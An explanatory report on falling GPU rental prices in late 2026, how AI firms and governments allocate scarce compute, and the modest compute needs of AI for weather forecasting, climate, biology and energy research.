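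Even the same chip rented for the same term can be a different product, because only some prices include fast links to thousands of other chips. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, an Italian analysis, gives a hypothetical example in which a company rents 100 GPUs for 100 hours at $4 per GPU-hour, for a total of $40,000. Another supplier charges 10 per cent less, but the job takes 120 hours there, so the bill comes to $43,200, which is 8 per cent more.

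The published indices also miss much of the market. They draw mostly on neoclouds and include little data on the hyperscalers, which account for most of the demand for GPUs, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. In December, S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division publishes reference prices for oil, gas and power, introduced daily prices for four Nvidia chips. It quotes on-demand and interruptible rentals separately, both by the hour and per million output tokens. That should make like-for-like comparisons easier, but the prices cover only publicly available services in the United States, which leaves out the private contracts for the largest clusters.

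### The fall in prices in November

On 24 November, SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs of a "broader pricing cooldown" in the market for Nvidia's chips, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). Its main example was SpaceX, which had cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had still seen rents rising.

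SpaceX was also looking for a new customer to lease about 50,000 H200s. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on them, though neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed this. SpaceX was offering the chips for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, well below the market rate at the time. It presumably would not have offered that discount so far ahead if it expected rental prices to recover soon.

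Ornn's index of completed rentals had also started falling. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gave the latest prices and how far they had fallen from their peaks. The peaks in the third column are calculated from those two figures.

| Chip | Price around 23 November | Approximate peak | Date of peak | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $9.07 | $9.95 | 8 November | 8.8% |
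| H200 | $6.53 | $7.77 | 11 November | 16% |
| B300 | $10.87 | $14.30 | Mid-October | 24% |

SpaceX's old price was a little above the October peak for a B300, and its new range includes the November price, so the company may just have been catching up with the market.

More signs of spare capacity followed. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of that story, reported that sellers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear unsold servers. An executive at an inference company said multi-year rates for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the startup Featherless AI, had just agreed to lease two kinds of Blackwell chip for three to five years at up to 20 per cent less than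 the October average.

Some companies that had ordered too much compute were now selling it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, published on 3 December, reported that startups were quietly trying to rent out servers, including one that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. On 4 December, SemiAnalysis estimated that B300 and GB300 contract prices had fallen by an average of 10 per cent in November. For many contracts, it was the first monthly fall on record.

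Some investors saw a glut forming, and supply was growing. In June, JPMorgan had estimated that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules had also stopped Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which left capacity there for others to rent and would probably send more chips to the United States. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, warned that prices could fall further if the reports of large cuts were true.

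The evidence for a general glut is weaker than the headlines suggested. At one GPU contract trading event, 59 per cent of participants were sellers and only 23 per cent were buyers, but people with unwanted contracts have more reason than most to attend. The 30 to 40 per cent fall comes from a single unnamed executive and is several times the average that SemiAnalysis found. SemiAnalysis said the November decline did not reflect weak demand, according to Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig*. In the same month, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies that lease and resell capacity were finding it harder to get enough.

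Some sellers may have cut prices because of their debts, since an owner with loan payments due can't leave chips idle while it waits for a better offer. CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to record lows, and the finance arm of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise was refusing credit to young AI cloud companies.

According to *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, a Vietnamese report by CafeF, analysts at New Street Research saw SpaceX's cut as bringing small customers close to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, not as a price collapse. That fits the size of the cut but doesn't explain why SpaceX made it in November. Small customers had been paying several dollars an hour extra because they had nowhere else to go, and SpaceX is unlikely to have given up that money if they still had no alternative. SpaceX did have a reason to move before its rivals, though, because most of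 its leases are short and it expects many new chips in 2027.

Musk offered a third explanation in late November, when he said that rents were rising for large, complete clusters suited to training and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported that he repeated this in December, after SemiAnalysis published its 10 per cent figure. He gave no prices, and because SpaceX rents out very large clusters, he gains if customers believe that these are getting more expensive. Still, the claim is plausible, since training needs linked clusters and a startup with leftover capacity is likely to be selling a small block. It would also explain how some buyers could struggle to find chips while others tried to get rid of theirs.

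Figures available in early December suggest that the shortage had partly eased. Small blocks of chips had become cheaper, but the B200 still cost 48 per cent more than in late August. A startup looking for a few hundred chips was better off than in October but much worse off than in the spring. Prices for some chips had also risen slightly again by the end of November. The prices in large private contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Musk is right about the top of the market.

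### Usage limits

Companies that sell AI services could respond to a shortage by raising prices until some customers stop buying. In the spring of 2026 most hesitated to do this, because they were competing for users who could easily switch. Xing argues that providers even sell tokens below cost to win market share, but he doesn't measure those costs.

Anthropic's experience shows what can happen when demand exceeds capacity and prices don't rise. The company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and its service failed repeatedly from mid-February. Over the 90 days to 8 April, the interface that other companies' software uses was available 98.95 per cent of the time, so it was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99 per cent that customers expect from a cloud company, it would have been down for 13 minutes. David Hsu, head of the software company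 Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved his company's agent to OpenAI because of the failures.

An outage is a poor way to ration compute because it stops urgent and trivial work alike. In late March, Anthropic began to limit how many tokens subscribers could use between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. For a time it also doubled their allowance in quieter hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Shifting use to quieter hours makes sense because compute can't be stored, and a job moved from morning to midnight uses a chip that might otherwise have been idle.

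How much the change affected people depended on where they lived. The restricted hours cover the morning in New York and the afternoon in London, but run from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Tokyo. One programmer complained of reaching the limit in 45 minutes after weeks of never reaching it.

GitHub did something similar with Copilot, its coding assistant. On 10 April it announced new caps, citing rapid growth, intensive use and the number of people using it at once. Anyone who reached a cap had to wait or switch to another model. Ten days later GitHub stopped accepting new subscriptions, which favoured existing subscribers over newcomers.

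Usage limits apply regardless of how valuable the work is. Suppose two people pay the same monthly fee, and one is repairing a hospital's booking system while the other is making a game for fun. They run out of tokens at the same point, even though the hospital would pay for more. A higher price would let the hospital continue, but it might exclude a student who can barely afford the current fee.

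Many companies now combine fixed fees with charges for usage. In March, Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas and let customers buy extra usage at the price developers pay for tokens. In early April, OpenAI switched business customers of its coding agent, Codex, from per-message to per-token pricing. It also added a $100 plan for long sessions and adjusted its cheaper plan to favor short ones. Light users keep a predictable bill under these arrangements, while heavy users increasingly pay for the compute they use.

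### How AI companies divide their own compute

Companies face similar choices when they divide chips among their own teams, but usually without setting a price. A manager who gives a chip to one team gives up what another team would have done with it. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up.

The owner of a B200 could rent it out for about $9 an hour. Suppose that using it to serve customers for an hour would earn $12 after other expenses, and that a researcher wants the same hour for an experiment. The researcher thinks the experiment has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding an improvement worth $150,000. That makes it worth $15 on average, so it should get the chip, at an opportunity cost of $12. If a rush of customers raises the value of serving to $18, the experiment should wait.

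Training runs compete for whole blocks of chips because they can't use single spare hours. A run that needs 10,000 linked chips for 60 days uses 14.4 million chip-hours. If customers would pay $12 per chip-hour, the company gives up about $173 million in revenue by using the chips for training.

These values are not equally reliable. The $12 appears in the company's accounts within weeks, while the $15 is a guess by someone who wants to run the experiment. A manager under pressure to show revenue will tend to trust the $12.

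Sora lost such a contest. The app's daily losses didn't include what coding customers would have paid for the same chips. Business demand was rising quickly, and the number of tokens processed through OpenAI's interface for developers went from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was making "very tough trades" and leaving projects undone for lack of compute.

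SpaceX has rented chips to competitors of its own model, Grok. In 2025, before SpaceX bought xAI, xAI reportedly used less than half the capacity of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, so SpaceX could take on outside customers with little effect on its own work. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reported that by August 2026, Musk had temporarily renamed a staff chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete" and was telling engineers that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. A Morningstar analyst thought SpaceX earned much more from renting out compute than from Grok.

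Then in December Musk appealed to other companies to rent GB300s to SpaceX. He wanted to run Grok for its users on those chips and keep the unrented part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest cluster, for training. SpaceX was cutting its own rents, but it still had a reason to rent chips from others. Unlike training, answering users' requests can be split across many small blocks of chips, so using a large linked cluster for it would be wasteful if smaller ones were available.

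Google's disputes over compute show how much its allocation depends on who makes the decision. In 2024 the company paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher who had left to found a startup. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, though he may have had other reasons. Google has a formal process for allocating compute, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it for projects he considers important, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. The same report described Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory until August, as frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. Such research is easy to cut because it has no customers to argue for it and may take years to show results. Google needs so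 many chips that it pays SpaceX $920 million a month for more.

AI agents that do research have recently added to the competition for compute. OpenAI reported that its median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices. At the late-November rent of about $9 an hour, that would rent 11 B200s around the clock. The usage of each researcher in the top tenth would rent more than 100. The agents occupy fewer chips than this, since list prices presumably include a profit margin.

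List prices are a good measure of what its researchers' agents cost OpenAI when customers are waiting for compute, because the company gives up roughly the list price of every token the agents use. They overstate the cost when chips would otherwise be idle at night, since running the agents then costs little more than the electricity. An agent that launches experiments also needs compute both for the model that plans the work and for the experiments themselves, so researchers with very productive agents may wait longer for chips to test their ideas.

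## What AI for medicine, energy and climate needs in compute

Most AI models for science and medicine need far less compute than a frontier language model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained its AI forecasting system, AIFS, on 64 chips in about a week, as Lang, Alexe and colleagues reported in *AIFS* (2024). The largest biological models are much closer to language models in the compute they need.

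The table below compares published training runs. Figures for other weather models come from Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, and from *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026). *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025), a survey, lists the hardware used for models of DNA and proteins. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by training hours. The last row uses the low end of Scientific American's range for frontier models, interpreted here as 20,000 chips for three weeks.

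| Model | Subject | Chips and training time | Chip-hours | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | Weather | 1 A100, 5.5 days | 130 | Colfescu and colleagues, 2026 |
| AIFS | Weather | 64 A100s, about a week | 11,000 | Lang and colleagues, 2024 |
| GraphCast | Weather | 32 TPU v4s, 4 weeks | 22,000 | Colfescu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | DNA | 128 A100s, 28 days | 86,000 | *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics*, 2025 |
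| FourCastNet 3 | Weather | 256 to 1,024 GPUs in three stages, 101 hours | 90,000 | *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, 2026 |
| Pangu-Weather | Weather | 192 V100s, 64 days | 295,000 | Colfescu and colleagues, 2026 |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | 768 A100s, 150 days | 2.8 million | *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics*, 2025 |
| A frontier language model | Text | 20,000 chips, 3 weeks | 10 million | Scientific American, 2026 |

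These totals are only roughly comparable because the chips differ in speed. Pangu-Weather probably took less computing than Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 despite its higher total, because Huawei trained it on V100s, which date from 2017. The totals also leave out the experiments before each final run.

Even the smaller runs mostly need linked chips. One copy of AIFS is spread across four A100s in the same server. During training, 16 copies work on different examples and then combine their updates, which takes 64 A100s in total. A university can own a cluster of that size. FourCastNet 3's first training stage needed 1,024 H100s for 78 hours. That is harder to arrange because few owners of such a large cluster want to rent it out for just over three days, though Nvidia presumably had its own.

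### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses physics equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, one short step at a time. AIFS learned from records of past weather instead. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and feeds that prediction back in. Forty of these steps make a 10-day forecast.

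AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, produces a 10-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one A100. ECMWF's conventional 10-day forecast takes about 30 minutes on 128 supercomputer nodes, or 64 node-hours. The conventional forecast is more detailed, with roughly 11 times as many grid points, but that explains only part of the difference.

The energy saving is less certain. *FourCastNet* (2022) claimed that the early Nvidia-led model of the same name used 12,000 to 24,000 times less energy than ECMWF's conventional forecasts. When ECMWF (2025) put its AIFS model into daily operation on 25 February 2025, it said the model used about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. Neither figure includes training. Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of forecasting energy for any of the weather systems they assessed, but cite an estimate of 21 to 1,273 times less energy over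 a year with training included. Even a 21-fold reduction is large, but the range is too wide to support any single figure.

Training matters so much because running the model takes very little compute. AIFS makes its main forecast four times a day, which uses about 61 A100-hours a year, against 11,000 for training. For GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model, Colfescu and colleagues put training at about 2,900 kilowatt-hours and a five-day forecast at roughly 0.0011. At four forecasts a day, GraphCast would take about 1,800 years to use as much energy as its training did. A weather centre's bill for AI therefore depends mainly on how often it trains a new model. Running the model is a much larger share of the work for chatbots, and serving users takes about half of OpenAI's compute.

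ECMWF used some of the saving to make more forecasts. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, to estimate how likely each outcome is. In 2025 ECMWF began running a 51-member AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, four times a day to forecast 15 days ahead. If each member takes as long per forecast day as the original AIFS, the ensemble needs 76 times the computing of the single forecast. That is still only about 4,700 A100-hours a year, a little over half of one A100's time.

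ECMWF could run a much larger AI ensemble. A thousand members would occupy about ten A100s, and Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that the model can generate as many members as forecasters want by starting from different random numbers. Yet the AI ensemble is the same size as the conventional one. ECMWF next aims to use a finer grid and shorter time steps and to model more parts of the Earth system, all of which take more compute per forecast.

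A finer grid could help AI models forecast extreme rain. When Storm Hans hit the southern Alps in April 2025, up to 446 millimetres of rain fell in 24 hours. The AI and conventional ensembles both predicted too little, and the AI ensemble appeared to miss by more. Its grid spacing is about 30 kilometres, compared with 9 for the conventional ensemble, which probably explains part of the error. Matching the 9-kilometre grid would require about 11 times as many grid points.

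A forecast also has a deadline. One A100 would need more than three hours to run all 51 members, and by then the forecast would have lost some of its value. To finish in 15 minutes, ECMWF would need 13 chips, but it would use them for this work for only an hour a day. A weather centre therefore can't rely on cheap rentals that the owner may interrupt, but it can lend its chips to other users between forecasts.

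For now, ECMWF runs its AI forecasts alongside its conventional ones, so they add a small amount to its total compute, even though each one takes far less compute than a conventional forecast. AIFS also still depends on physics models. It gets its starting conditions from ECMWF's physics-based system and was trained mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made partly with a physics model. ECMWF is exploring hybrids of the two approaches.

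### Climate models

Climate research has gained less from AI than weather forecasting has. A weather model can learn from decades of similar days, while a climate model has to work for conditions that nobody has recorded, such as a much warmer ocean. It also has to keep the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice consistent with one another over decades or centuries. Some researchers are therefore putting AI components inside physics-based models, but this work has progressed more slowly.

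More compute has helped conventional climate models, but large improvements require far more of it. Colfescu and colleagues compared 159 models from an international project in which research groups run the same experiments. Since 1995, error has fallen by about 13.5 per cent each time the estimated compute doubled. At that rate, halving the error takes about 28 times the compute, or 4.8 doublings. Scientists also improved the equations over those years, so extra chips alone would probably achieve less.

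Improvements in accuracy varied widely around the average. Between the first and the most recent generation of models, errors in surface air temperature fell by well over half, while errors in precipitation fell by only 7 per cent. Compute for a typical model rose about 29-fold over the same period. Running the same kind of model on a bigger computer is therefore unlikely to help much if a planner needs to know about rainfall.

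Modellers hope that much finer grids will represent storms directly instead of approximating them. Halving the grid spacing creates four times as many columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computing required rises about eightfold. Reducing the spacing from 9 kilometres to 1 would take roughly 700 times as much computing, even without extra vertical layers.

Kilometre-scale climate models still need supercomputers, and AI only partly removes that need. The ERA5 training data has a grid of about 31 kilometres, so an AI model with kilometre detail would need other data, much of which would have to come from physics simulations. Electricity and data movement also limit these simulations on the largest supercomputers, and a large delivery of AI accelerators wouldn't remove those limits.

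### Medicine and biology

Biology has both the largest and some of the smallest scientific training runs. xTrimoPGLM, the protein model in the table, used more than a quarter as many chip-hours as the language model in the last row. Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, trained on 12 V100s in about three days. A modest university cluster can train many useful models, but probably not the largest.

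Running a biological model can be harder than running a weather model. Evo 2 is a family of models that read DNA. According to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), its 7B version needs at least eight H100s to read a sequence of a million bases, the chemical letters of DNA. A server with eight H100s cost $250,000 to $350,000 in 2025, more than most academic laboratories can pay. Many laboratories can therefore run such models only on short sequences, and can't use them to look for large rearrangements of a genome.

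Memory is the main reason for this. The 7B version actually has 6.5 billion parameters, according to *C3P* (2026), a paper on a smaller DNA model. At two bytes each, they take up 13 of the 80 gigabytes on one H100. The other seven chips are needed mostly to hold the intermediate results for a million bases. The arithmetic is modest by comparison. Excluding attention, it takes 13 quadrillion operations, at two per parameter for each base. A Blackwell chip running at its theoretical top speed would finish them in less than two seconds.

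The purchase price also overstates the problem for occasional users, who may be able to rent instead. At mid-October rates, a laboratory could rent eight H100s for a total of $22 to $28 an hour. But it would need to find all eight in one server and have permission to send the DNA there, which it may not have for patients' genomes.

Reading a medical scan needs very little compute. Suppose a screening programme reads a million breast scans a year, and each takes ten seconds on a B200. The programme would use about 2,800 chip-hours, less than a third of the hours one chip can run in a year. At $9 an hour, the compute for each scan would cost 2.5 cents. If rents doubled, it would cost 5 cents, still trivial beside the cost of the appointment. Training costs more, but the developer can spread that cost over every hospital that uses the tool.

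The hospital's bigger problem is that it needs its own hardware if patient scans have to stay on site. A hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year would use a B200 for only 56 of the year's 8,760 hours. An older, cheaper chip would do just as well if the model fits in its memory. Because the hospital wouldn't be renting, a jump in the rental price of B200s would hardly affect it.

Some scientists get around such restrictions in ways their employers may not like. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reported that 45 per cent of 150 laboratory scientists surveyed in November 2025 were using public AI tools through personal accounts. For some data there are safer arrangements, such as OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse health records securely.

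Drug companies also use a lot of ordinary language-model output. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group, 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting. Another 21 per cent saw it in research analysis, and only 1 per cent in the wet lab, where scientists handle cells and chemicals. A company drafting a drug application buys the same kind of tokens as a software company, so it faces the same price rises and usage limits. It can usually pay more than a university.

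### Energy

In fusion research, good data is harder to get than compute. Researchers use neural networks in place of slow simulations and to help control plasma, the extremely hot matter in which fusion happens. They train these networks on data from experiments in machines such as the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, which operated for 40 years. Each pulse of plasma is expensive and covers only a narrow range of conditions.

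*Fusion future*, published by ITER, the international project building a large fusion reactor in France, describes a workshop where a speaker named Gibbs said that for language models, data is cheap and training is very expensive. For AI that learns from physical systems, Gibbs said, "the data is expensive, but the training is not." This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but it fits the field's priorities. Google DeepMind (2026) surveyed the data that AI for fusion needs, and UKAEA, Britain's fusion agency, reported that the work drew on interviews with 25 experts. More AI chips would help little if the records of old experiments are missing or hard to use.

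Materials research runs into a different limit, which is how fast laboratories can test candidates. A chemist looking for a new catalyst, perhaps for making hydrogen, has an almost endless choice of structures. An AI system can rank them, but someone still has to make and measure the best ones. Twice the compute could give the chemist a better list or just a longer one, and a longer list doesn't help if the laboratory can test only ten candidates a month.

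### Whether commercial demand has displaced scientific work

There is little direct evidence that chatbots and coding agents have delayed medical, energy or climate research. The clearest complaints in 2026 came from universities and start-ups in general, and rarely included evidence of who got the chips instead.

Indian universities said affordable and reliable computing was getting harder to find, according to Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand* (November 2026). RV University in Bengaluru was considering sharing machines with its neighbours. Its vice-chancellor, Ram Kumar Kakani, said academia received a very small share of India's compute and subsidies. But Mint attributed the shortage largely to growing research on language models and agents, which suggests that the universities' own demand contributed to it.

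Some of these models need only modest compute. Cochin University of Science and Technology opened its 24 A100 GPUs to other institutions for a fee, and in principle those chips could train a weather model like AIFS in under three weeks. But a climate group would have to compete for that time on a small shared cluster, which language-model researchers may want for the same period.

In Britain, companies and university scientists share the country's two public AI supercomputers. The machines had supported 414 projects at 43 universities, and an official evaluation found that they had enough capacity for their users during its study period. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reported that demand was now starting to look constrained by capacity, in particular because a government-backed fund was giving start-ups time on the machines. Further start-up allocations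 could plausibly lengthen the wait for scientists, though the evaluation did not find that any project had lost its place.

The commercial cloud has become less suited to scientific work. In April 2026 Microsoft required customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026), a Brazilian report. That minimum is about 800 times the chip-hours AIFS needed for training, and Blackwell chips are much faster than the ones AIFS used. Microsoft could also withdraw access if servers sat idle for a few hours. A research group that trains a model for a week and then spends a month studying the results could not use chips on those terms.

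The victims in Exame's report, however, were AI start-ups backed by well-known investors. The report also cited an estimate by Cast AI, which sells cloud-management software, that 95 per cent of the GPU capacity reserved by thousands of organisations was idle. Exame attributed this to fear of losing access later. Cast AI benefits from making waste look large, but even if the true figure is half that, hoarding in those organisations keeps nearly as many chips from scientists as productive commercial work does.

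Testing often delays research more than waiting for compute does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the company's Co-Scientist agent a problem that his team had spent most of a decade working out. In two days, it suggested the same explanation for how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. Without the experiments his team had already done, that explanation would have been one of five untested ideas, and waiting another week for compute would have added little to the years of laboratory work.

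In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. It picked three, and two blocked the scarring in tests on live human liver cells. Peltz picked two others himself, and neither helped. He could only find out that the agent's choices were better by testing them. Google sells AI to scientists and has reason to choose flattering examples, but its broader point is still convincing because cells take time to grow however many chips a laboratory has, and many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities.

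Compute may become a bigger constraint as scientists use more agents. Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more on agents, even as each unit of AI capability gets cheaper, because agents will take on longer and more complex tasks. A biologist who trains no models could then run short of compute because they can't afford enough tokens. Grants written before agents were useful are unlikely to cover the monthly bill.

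For researchers who run their own models, the shortage depends heavily on which chips they need. In August 2026, Bede, a supercomputer shared by universities in northern England, had too many users for its newer Grace-Hopper chips and too few for its V100s, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). The V100s are still good at the high-precision arithmetic that many physics simulations use. A climate scientist with a suitable simulation could get time on them quickly, while a biologist running Evo 2 on a million bases would probably have to queue for the Grace-Hopper chips.

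## How governments reserve and steer compute

On most public supercomputers, researchers apply for time instead of renting it, and a committee decides who gets it. Several governments expanded such schemes in 2026. Governments can also subsidise rentals, give some users priority, speed up permits for data centres, or limit data centres and their uses. Most of these measures change who gets chips without increasing the number of chips.

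### From application to expiry date

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a typical scheme. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in 2024. Companies and federally funded centres contribute chips, data and AI models, and American researchers and teachers apply to use them. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026) describes the steps for applicants.

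Teams can apply at any time, and an application can be at most three pages long. The work must involve AI, and the team must work in the United States and make its results public. About a third of the application is a calculation of how many chips the team needs and for how long. A team that can't yet calculate this can apply for a small trial award, which takes about two weeks to review, and use it to measure its needs on the real machine.

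Reviewers assess applications about once a month, with at least two reviewers for each. They consider whether the method is sound, whether the team could start immediately and whether the project needs NAIRR's machines. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources then matches the successful projects to machines, and it may grant less than a team asked for. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

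The award is usually a number of GPU-hours. With 8,000 GPU-hours, a team can use 8 GPUs for 1,000 hours or 80 GPUs for 100. But the award doesn't normally reserve any particular chips. The team submits each job to a queue, and scheduling software starts the job when enough chips are free, so a job that needs 80 GPUs will usually wait longer than one that needs 8.

NAIRR awards expire after 12 months. A team that runs out of hours early may have to rely on spare capacity. At one of Argonne National Laboratory's computing centres, users who have used up their quarterly award move to a "backfill" queue, where jobs of up to 12 hours run in the gaps between other people's work, according to LCRC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Q2 Allocations*.

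Other schemes have fixed deadlines. The American atmospheric research centre NCAR reviews large requests twice a year. Unidata's *University Allocations of NSF NCAR HPC Resources Available* gave 4 March as the deadline for up to 500,000 GPU-hours on NCAR's 328 A100s, and researchers who missed it had to wait six months to make a large request. By contrast, the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, offers small firms and beginners access within two working days, first come, first served, according to its *Playground Access to AI factories*.

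A market ranks uses of compute by what people will pay. In the earlier example of a hospital, a video studio and a coding firm, the hospital comes last because it can afford only $2 an hour, but a review panel can put it first. Panels can also support work that has no customers yet. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one team building a model to help plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and another that found ways to make coding assistants insert malicious code.

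Panels have weaknesses too. Three months is a long time in AI research, and reviewers rely heavily on the applicants' own estimates. The winners have little reason to economise, because they don't pay for the hours and generally can't sell what they don't use, whereas someone who rents chips saves money by finishing early. Panels also favour experienced applicants, since reviewers want evidence that a team has handled jobs of a similar size. NAIRR's trial awards partly remedy this.

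### The main schemes in 2026

NAIRR is small by commercial standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated early in the pilot that its capacity equalled about 5,000 H100s. All the computing time it could allocate was probably enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. In January 2026, NAIRR's federally supported machines included about 1,360 H100-class chips across five systems. NAIRR shares at least some of its machines with other programmes.

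Company donations add to this, but they can stop. According to NSF, Nvidia's pledge included $24 million of time on its cloud, and Amazon pledged to support at least 20 projects. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed both companies' clouds, and Google's, as "on pause".

In September, UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) announced that NSF would pay the university's supercomputer centre $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. The money is for coordination, a website, training and user support. Even if the centre spent all of it on B200s at $9 an hour, it could keep fewer than 90 running for the five years.

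NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects but has no permanent status in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The task force that designed it had recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion, the American Institute of Physics reported. NSF doesn't expect to catch up with industry. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that the agency would be priced out of the most powerful systems. She wanted researchers to have broad access to the level below, close enough to the top that they could test an idea and then scale it up.

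The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, grew faster. It combines research grants with access to supercomputers and AI models. The department chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The total had reached 297 by October, when the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million for work such as fusion, geothermal energy, rare-earth extraction and enzyme design, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

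EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reported more than 5,000 proposals, so fewer than 6 per cent succeeded. Applicants were competing for research money as well as chips, so the low success rate is an imprecise measure of how scarce public compute is. Requests for computer time alone are also rising elsewhere. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 projects in its yearly competition, 32 more than the year before, and Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* counted 245 applications for 2026.

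Lux, the first new Genesis supercomputer, opened to scientists in November at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The lab had planned to install it in early 2026. Lux has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs in servers of eight, and OLCF, the centre that runs it, puts its yearly capacity at 3.5 million server-hours. Half of that, or 14 million GPU-hours, goes to Genesis. If the 297 projects shared it equally, each would get about 47,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running about five GPUs all year. That's enough to train a weather model like AIFS four times. Genesis's entire yearly share is not much more than the 10 million chip-hours at the low end of the range for training a single frontier language model.

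The other half of Lux is for AMD, which helped pay for the machine, and for paying customers. Each customer must buy at least 175,000 server-hours over six months. In chip-hours, that is more than 120 times what AIFS needed for training, so a small laboratory that fails to get a Genesis award can't simply buy time on the machine instead.

Two bigger systems planned for Argonne are behind schedule or still far off. In October 2025, HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* described plans for Equinox, with 10,000 chips in the first half of 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. In July 2026, ALCF's *Genesis Mission* still described both as in the early stages of development.

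In Europe, EuroHPC coordinates 19 AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for companies and researchers. Its largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. EuroHPC and national governments would jointly buy computing time at these sites. The largest must eventually have at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI Factory, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. That would be about 96,000 chips if the comparison is with JUPITER. The call closed on 12 November, and the sites are unlikely to open before 2028.

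Britain's AI Research Resource is further along. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and is already running. In 2026, start-ups with government backing began to use computing time that university researchers also want.

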